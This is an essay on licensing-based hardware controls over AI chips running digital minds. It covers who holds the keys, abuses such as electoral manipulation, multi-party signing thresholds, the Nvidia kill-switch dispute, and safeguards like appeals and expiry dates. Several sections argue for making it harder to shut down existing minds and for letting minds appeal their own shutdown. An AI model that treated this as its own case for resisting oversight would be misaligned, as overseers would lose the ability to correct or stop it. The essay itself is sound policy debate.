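If every AI chip needs regular renewals of its usage licence, whoever holds the secret key that signs them has power over every digital mind on those chips. The key holder can shut a computer down by not renewing its licence. This doesn't require searching the computer, so courts couldn't prevent it by blocking searches. Petrie, who designed two such systems, leaves open who should hold the key, though he mentions domestic regulators and countries that have joined an international agreement.

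### Who could hold the keys

A chipmaker decides which public key its chips use to check licences. In Petrie's firmware scheme, the chipmaker could later change that key with an update, so a state that held the licensing key would still depend on the manufacturer's good faith. In his security-block design, the key is part of the circuit and nobody can change it after manufacture. This prevents the chipmaker from betraying the state later, but the chip then uses the same key for its whole life, even if the matching secret key passes to a worse government. A chipmaker that also sold digital minds could delay licences for its competitors' customers, and Google already designs AI chips and builds AI models.

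Cloud companies could act sooner, because closing an account requires no new hardware. They could also favour their own digital minds without refusing anyone, by keeping the newest chips for themselves and charging competitors more for the rest. Many customers would have few alternatives. Gomes cites a 2024 count of public cloud regions, which were in only 39 countries and offered GPUs in 30 of them.

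The United States has by far the most leverage of any state. Gomes cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that it has about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, and China about 15%. Ansari quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who calls American limits on chip exports the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime". Those limits mostly affect who can buy a chip. If an American government held the licensing keys, it could also disable chips already sold. It could then shut down digital minds in another country while licensing as many as it liked for its own army.

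A group of states might be less partial. Gomes wants an international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and Belfield has proposed a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But that treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. A similar chip agreement could let its founders create digital minds freely while everyone else needed permission.

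### Votes and jobs

Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either modify "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of such minds. Requiring a licence to create them would stop a company from mass-producing voters, but the licensing authority could then do so legally.

Suppose a country has ten million voters, and 45% of them support the government. The government licenses *m* million new minds, who can vote, and it prefers applications from developers whose minds tend to agree with it, so 80% of the new minds support it. It wins the next election if

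4.5 + 0.8*m* > 5.5 + 0.2*m*, or *m* > 1.67.

About 1.7 million licences would be enough. Officials might be able to defend each one as providing a nurse for a hospital or a companion for a lonely person. Only someone who could compare the successful applications with the rejected ones would notice the bias.

If chips load only signed weights, the authority could go further and refuse to sign any model whose political views it disliked. It could also stop opponents from voting. If a million digital citizens supported the opposition, officials could renew their chips' licences a day late, so that they missed the election, and blame a technical fault. A waiting period before new minds can vote would slow the addition of supporters, but it would not protect established voters whose chips stopped on election day. A law could forbid interruptions near an election, or let digital minds vote over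 several weeks.

The authority would have similar power over the economy. If most workers are digital, a licence for 10,000 minds is permission to employ 10,000 workers. In India, from 1951 until reforms in 1991, many firms needed government permission to build or expand a factory. In 1967 the economist R. K. Hazari reported that large business groups, above all the Birla group, had filed many applications to take up the permitted capacity before their competitors could. An AI company could likewise use up a national quota by applying for far more minds than it needed.

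An Indian factory usually kept running once it had its licence, whereas a digital workforce might need a renewal every month. A business owner who depended on these renewals would hesitate to give money to an opposition party, even if no official had ever threatened to withhold one.

The keys would also be a valuable target in a coup or a war. Bostrom and Shulman point out that killing a human population destroys a country's production, while an attacker who replaces a digital population can keep using the hardware. Someone who seized the keys could let the existing workers' allowances run out, then license a loyal workforce on the same chips.

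### Enforcement that nobody has to carry out

Tyrants have usually needed the help of many people. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the philosopher David Hume remarked that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but had to win over his own soldiers. Soldiers and police officers who find an order shameful can refuse it or carry it out badly.

An authority that could stop chips would need far fewer helpers. Petrie gives the example of a million chips, each with a thousand security blocks, where every block needs two licences a day. That makes two billion licences to sign each day, so computers would have to sign them automatically for every chip on an approved list. An official might only have to delete some lines from the list to shut down a thousand minds. A technician who saw the change might not know that any minds were running on those chips.

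Bostrom and Shulman fear that advanced AI could make despots harder to overthrow, and so less inclined to accommodate the public or the rest of the elite. They also expect that a ruler could make exact copies of a mind committed to enforcing tyranny. They would therefore allow autonomous AI police and armies only under the joint control of several parts of society. In a country full of digital minds, an automatic licensing system could do as much harm as an army, even without weapons, so it seems to need the same precaution.

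Ordinary people would also lose a way to resist. The American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required citizens to help capture people who had escaped from slavery, and many refused. In 1851 a crowd in Boston rescued Shadrach Minkins from a federal courtroom, and he reached Canada. Prosecutors charged several of the rescuers, but no jury convicted them. A family might be just as brave in sheltering an unlicensed digital mind, but the mind would still stop unless they found a chip that could run it without a licence.

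*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes controls that would make dangerous AI development "not only illegal but logistically and technically infeasible". Such controls are attractive if the forbidden act could kill millions of people, but much less so if the law may be wrong about who is allowed to exist.

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain examined this kind of control, which he calls perfect enforcement, in *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008). One of his examples is a patent case that TiVo won in 2006 against EchoStar, a rival maker of television equipment. A federal judge in Texas ordered EchoStar to disable the recording function in most of the infringing machines, including those already in customers' homes, which EchoStar could do remotely. An appeal court suspended the order, but that single ruling could have stopped millions of households from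 using their machines to record, though they had taken no part in the case.

Zittrain worries that perfect enforcement would remove a protection people have against bad laws, and that governments with no respect for the rule of law can use the same technology. Many laws are tolerable partly because the police ignore small violations. A licensing law might require a licence for every copy of a mind, and legislators might expect officials to overlook a backup that someone started by mistake. A chip that enforced the law would block every unlicensed copy, including that backup.

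Hardware controls would be far from perfect, because old chips and home computers would escape them. These gaps would let some cruel creators evade the law, but they would also offer refuge to persecuted minds small enough to run without a data centre.

### Would automation stop officials from discriminating?

A defender of automatic enforcement can reply that officials who have the discretion to ignore a bad law can also use it to apply a good law unfairly. A chip checks a signature the same way whether its owner is rich or poor. This is a serious point, because Shields thinks the strongest reasons for caution about licensing parents are the state's abuse of power and the discrimination that would probably result.

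One of the abuses Shields lists is the removal of Indigenous children from their families in Australia and Canada. The prejudice was in the policy itself, so an automated system that applied it without exception would have taken more children, because officials could not have used their discretion to quietly leave a family alone.

Automation might have helped some of the unmarried mothers in Ireland and Britain whose babies were adopted illegally. A system that required proof of the mother's consent could have blocked those adoptions, if the people arranging them could not forge the proof. But a digital signature shows who approved a record, not whether the record is true.

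Shields also mentions white Australian mothers whom officials judged "unfit", and says that child protection today still has racist and classist effects. In these cases, much of the unfairness comes from judgements about individual families. Somebody would still have to judge applicants for a creation licence, and the hardware would enforce those judgements whether or not they were fair. So the reply succeeds only where the rule is fair, the facts are easy to check and the problem is the official enforcing the rule.

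Automation also gives programmers new discretion. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay and colleagues gave 52 programmers the same record of a car's speed during a commute and the speed limits, and asked each to write software that issued tickets. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every reading above the limit. A digital mind is much harder to define than a speed limit, so programmers would probably disagree even more about how to enforce a creation licence.

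Software can discriminate by design, too. The Dutch tax authority chose which childcare benefit claims to check using a program that treated a lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. The authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. A creation licence could also discriminate without mentioning any group. If every applicant needed $10 million of insurance, chips would enforce the rule impartially, but almost no private person could create a digital mind.

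### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

In 2025, American and Chinese officials put opposing pressure on Nvidia over remote access to its chips. The proposed US Chip Security Act left open the possibility of remote kill switches, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. After the United States lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, a hidden means of outside access. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia* reports that the company denied that it did.

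In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, so someone who gained control of a kill switch could do damage far beyond AI. Reber compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. That comparison would understate the danger if a digital mind were running on the chip, because the mind would depend on the chip to keep running.

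Much of Reber's argument is about secret backdoors, but a licensing law would be public and every buyer would know about the switch. His objection to single points of failure is stronger because it also applies to a public switch. He cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the American government introduced in 1993 and that gave officials a way to read the encrypted messages. The example fits his argument imperfectly because the chip's best-known flaw was mainly a failure of enforcement. The cryptographer Matt Blaze found in 1994 that users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access.

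Reber accepted phone features such as remote wiping because they are optional and the user controls them. Nvidia has since moved away from that standard for some customers. Its location-checking software, Fleet Intelligence, was optional when it was introduced in December 2025, but Nvidia is now making it compulsory for newer cloud companies abroad. Nvidia did not mention any way to stop a chip when it announced the requirement, so its position on kill switches appears unchanged.

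Newsroom America reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. This would be much closer to a usage licence than the Chip Security Act is, though the bill has nothing to do with digital minds.

A foreign buyer would need more than the manufacturer's word that a chip contained only the intended switch. Petrie suggests auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips to check for unauthorised changes. If Chinese engineers could do this themselves, they might accept that the chip had no hidden backdoor. They would still have reason to object to the disclosed switch if only Americans held the keys.

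### Five key holders

To prevent any one party from abusing the keys, Petrie recommends that several independent parties jointly approve each licence. The government planned a simple form of this for the Clipper Chip, splitting each chip's key between two agencies so that officials would need both halves.

Suppose five parties share control of a licensing system: a regulator, a court, a foreign government, a chipmaker, and an advocate for digital minds. If all five must approve each renewal, the chipmaker alone can shut down every mind by refusing. If any three approvals are enough, at least three parties must refuse to do this. In general, if *k* of *n* parties must approve, *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block every renewal.

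| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals that shut everything down | Holders who can renew against the others' wishes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 2 |

Requiring fewer signatures protects minds from a shutdown but also makes it easier for a small group to let a cruel creator keep operating.

Renewals could also fail by accident. Suppose each of the five holders has a 5% chance of failing to sign a given renewal, perhaps because of a power cut or a lost password, and that these failures are independent. If all five must sign, about 23% of renewals fail. If three are enough, about 0.12% fail, or one in 860. That is about one failure every 72 years with monthly renewals, but one every two years and four months with daily ones. More frequent renewals would let an authority enforce its decisions faster, but would also cause more accidental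 shutdowns.

These figures are too optimistic if the same event can affect several holders. If the regulator, the court and the chipmaker are all in one country, its government can put pressure on three of the five holders, which is enough to renew or refuse any licence. Spreading the holders across countries that distrust one another would be better, but rivals may use the keys to bargain. A government in a trade dispute could threaten to withhold its signature, and if two allies joined it, the three could block the renewal of every digital mind's licence until their demands were met.

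Rivals would also have to trust the software that collects the signatures. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem with AI systems that two hostile powers might build to enforce a treaty. If the two powers build the system together, the more skilled side may hide a flaw in it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less skilled side could design the system and the more skilled side could inspect it. This works only if the less skilled side can design it.

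Each of the five holders would also need to decide independently on changes to the approved list. With two billion signatures a day, their computers would sign automatically, so the holders would in effect be voting only on those changes. If one regulator maintained the list and the other four copied it, that regulator alone would control the licences, despite the five keys.

### Stopping by default or by order

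Petrie's chips stop unless someone renews their licences because, as he explains, nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet. If chips ran until they received an order to stop, a creator could avoid the order by unplugging a cable.

An official who wants no part in an injustice can normally protect the victim by doing nothing, but when a digital mind needs its licence renewed to keep running, doing nothing shuts it down. In the three-of-five system, a key holder who wanted to save a mind would have to persuade two others to sign the renewal. If a shutdown instead required an order signed by three holders, the mind would keep running whenever a strike, war or budget dispute stopped the holders from acting.

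The authority could combine expiring allowances with shutdown orders. Chips in registered data centres, whose locations it knows, could get allowances that last a year, and the authority would rely on shutdown orders in the meantime. If an operator ignored an order, police could go to the building and cut the power. This is slower than letting an allowance run out, but it again depends on people who can refuse to carry out the shutdown. Chips in unknown places would get short allowances. The main drawback is that a data centre that escaped the authority's control could run unlicensed minds for up to a year.

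The authority could also make it harder to stop an existing mind than to block a new one. It might require signatures from four of the five holders to start a new mind, but from only two to keep an existing one running. Any two holders could then block a new mind, but four would have to refuse before an existing one stopped. The hardware would have to distinguish starting a mind from continuing one, which a guarantee processor might be able to do but a simple meter could not. Two holders could also keep a mistreated mind with its creator, so the authority would need a separate power to move it.

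### Appeals, published rules and expiry dates

A mind cannot appeal for itself once it has been shut down. The authority should therefore have to announce a shutdown in advance and keep renewing the licence until an independent court has ruled. The mind should be able to bring the appeal, because its creator may prefer to pay a fine and let the mind be shut down. There would need to be an exception for urgent cases, such as a mind attacking a power grid, but a judge could review the decision within days while the mind's saved state was kept safe.

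The authority should also publish its rules, including the software that applies them. *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the legal scholar Danielle Citron, describes how programmers building a welfare system for Colorado put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. The system then made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions about people's benefits. Citron argues that such systems should record the rules behind each decision so that people can challenge it. The authority could also publish every refusal of a creation licence, with personal details removed, so that outsiders could check whether it was favouring government supporters, as in the example of the 1.7 million licences.

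An expiry date would limit the damage if the licensing system turned out to be a mistake. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them. If the electorate were full of digital minds that the licensing authority had selected, it might never vote to abolish the authority.

Governments often extend temporary powers, though. When Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, it set several surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. It later made most of them permanent and kept extending others until 2020.

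Ending the controls would also be awkward with Petrie's security blocks. Their public key is part of the circuit, and their allowance returns to zero whenever the power goes off, so the authority could not permanently unlock a chip with one very large licence. It could publish the secret key, which would let owners sign their own licences, but a government that wanted to keep its power would not do so. A more reliable method would be to build the expiry into the chip, so that each block stopped checking licences after, say, five years' worth of operations. This would make a promise to end the controls credible, because no later government could extend them on chips already sold, but cruel creators would buy the expired chips second-hand.

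### The power of creators without licensing

Digital minds would not be free even if no one were given these powers. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* describes the alternative as a regime in which creators and users do whatever they wish to digital minds, who have to endure it. Whoever runs a mind can already delete it, copy it, rewrite its goals or lock it in an empty virtual room without anyone else's approval, and the mind has no right of appeal.

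Saad doubts that competition and publicity would be enough to restrain creators, though they might restrain some. If protecting minds costs money, companies that protect them will lose business to companies that don't. Customers may not notice mistreatment, because a company can make a digital mind look happy without improving its life. A company that owned millions of minds could also gain political power, since it would control their jobs and, if they could vote, perhaps their votes. Saad adds that a state that allowed this might lose its legitimacy, because it would be protecting the rights of only a small part of the population it governed.

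One difference favours leaving power with creators. A cruel creator harms the minds it owns, while a corrupt authority could harm all of them at once. Suppose there are ten million digital minds, and creators mistreat 5% of them when there is no licensing. A licence reduces this to 1%, but there is a probability *p* that a tyrant captures the authority and mistreats every mind. Licensing leads to less mistreatment on average only if

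0.01(1 − *p*) + *p* < 0.05,

which means that *p* must be below about 4%. Few people would be confident that a powerful new institution had less than a 4% chance of falling into the wrong hands over several decades. The tyrant might also rule humans, and might be very hard to remove.

The acceptable risk of capture depends on what the authority can do and how many minds creators mistreat. If the authority can refuse to license new minds but cannot stop existing ones, a tyrant who seizes it can harm far fewer minds, so a higher risk would be acceptable. A much higher risk would also be acceptable if creators mistreat half of all minds rather than 5%.

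The creator also keeps most of its power under a licence. A company licensed to create 500 companions could delete one that complained, and the licensing authority would only add a second party able to shut it down. To reduce the total power over digital minds, the law would have to restrict creators as well, for example by requiring a court's permission before anyone deleted a mind against its will.
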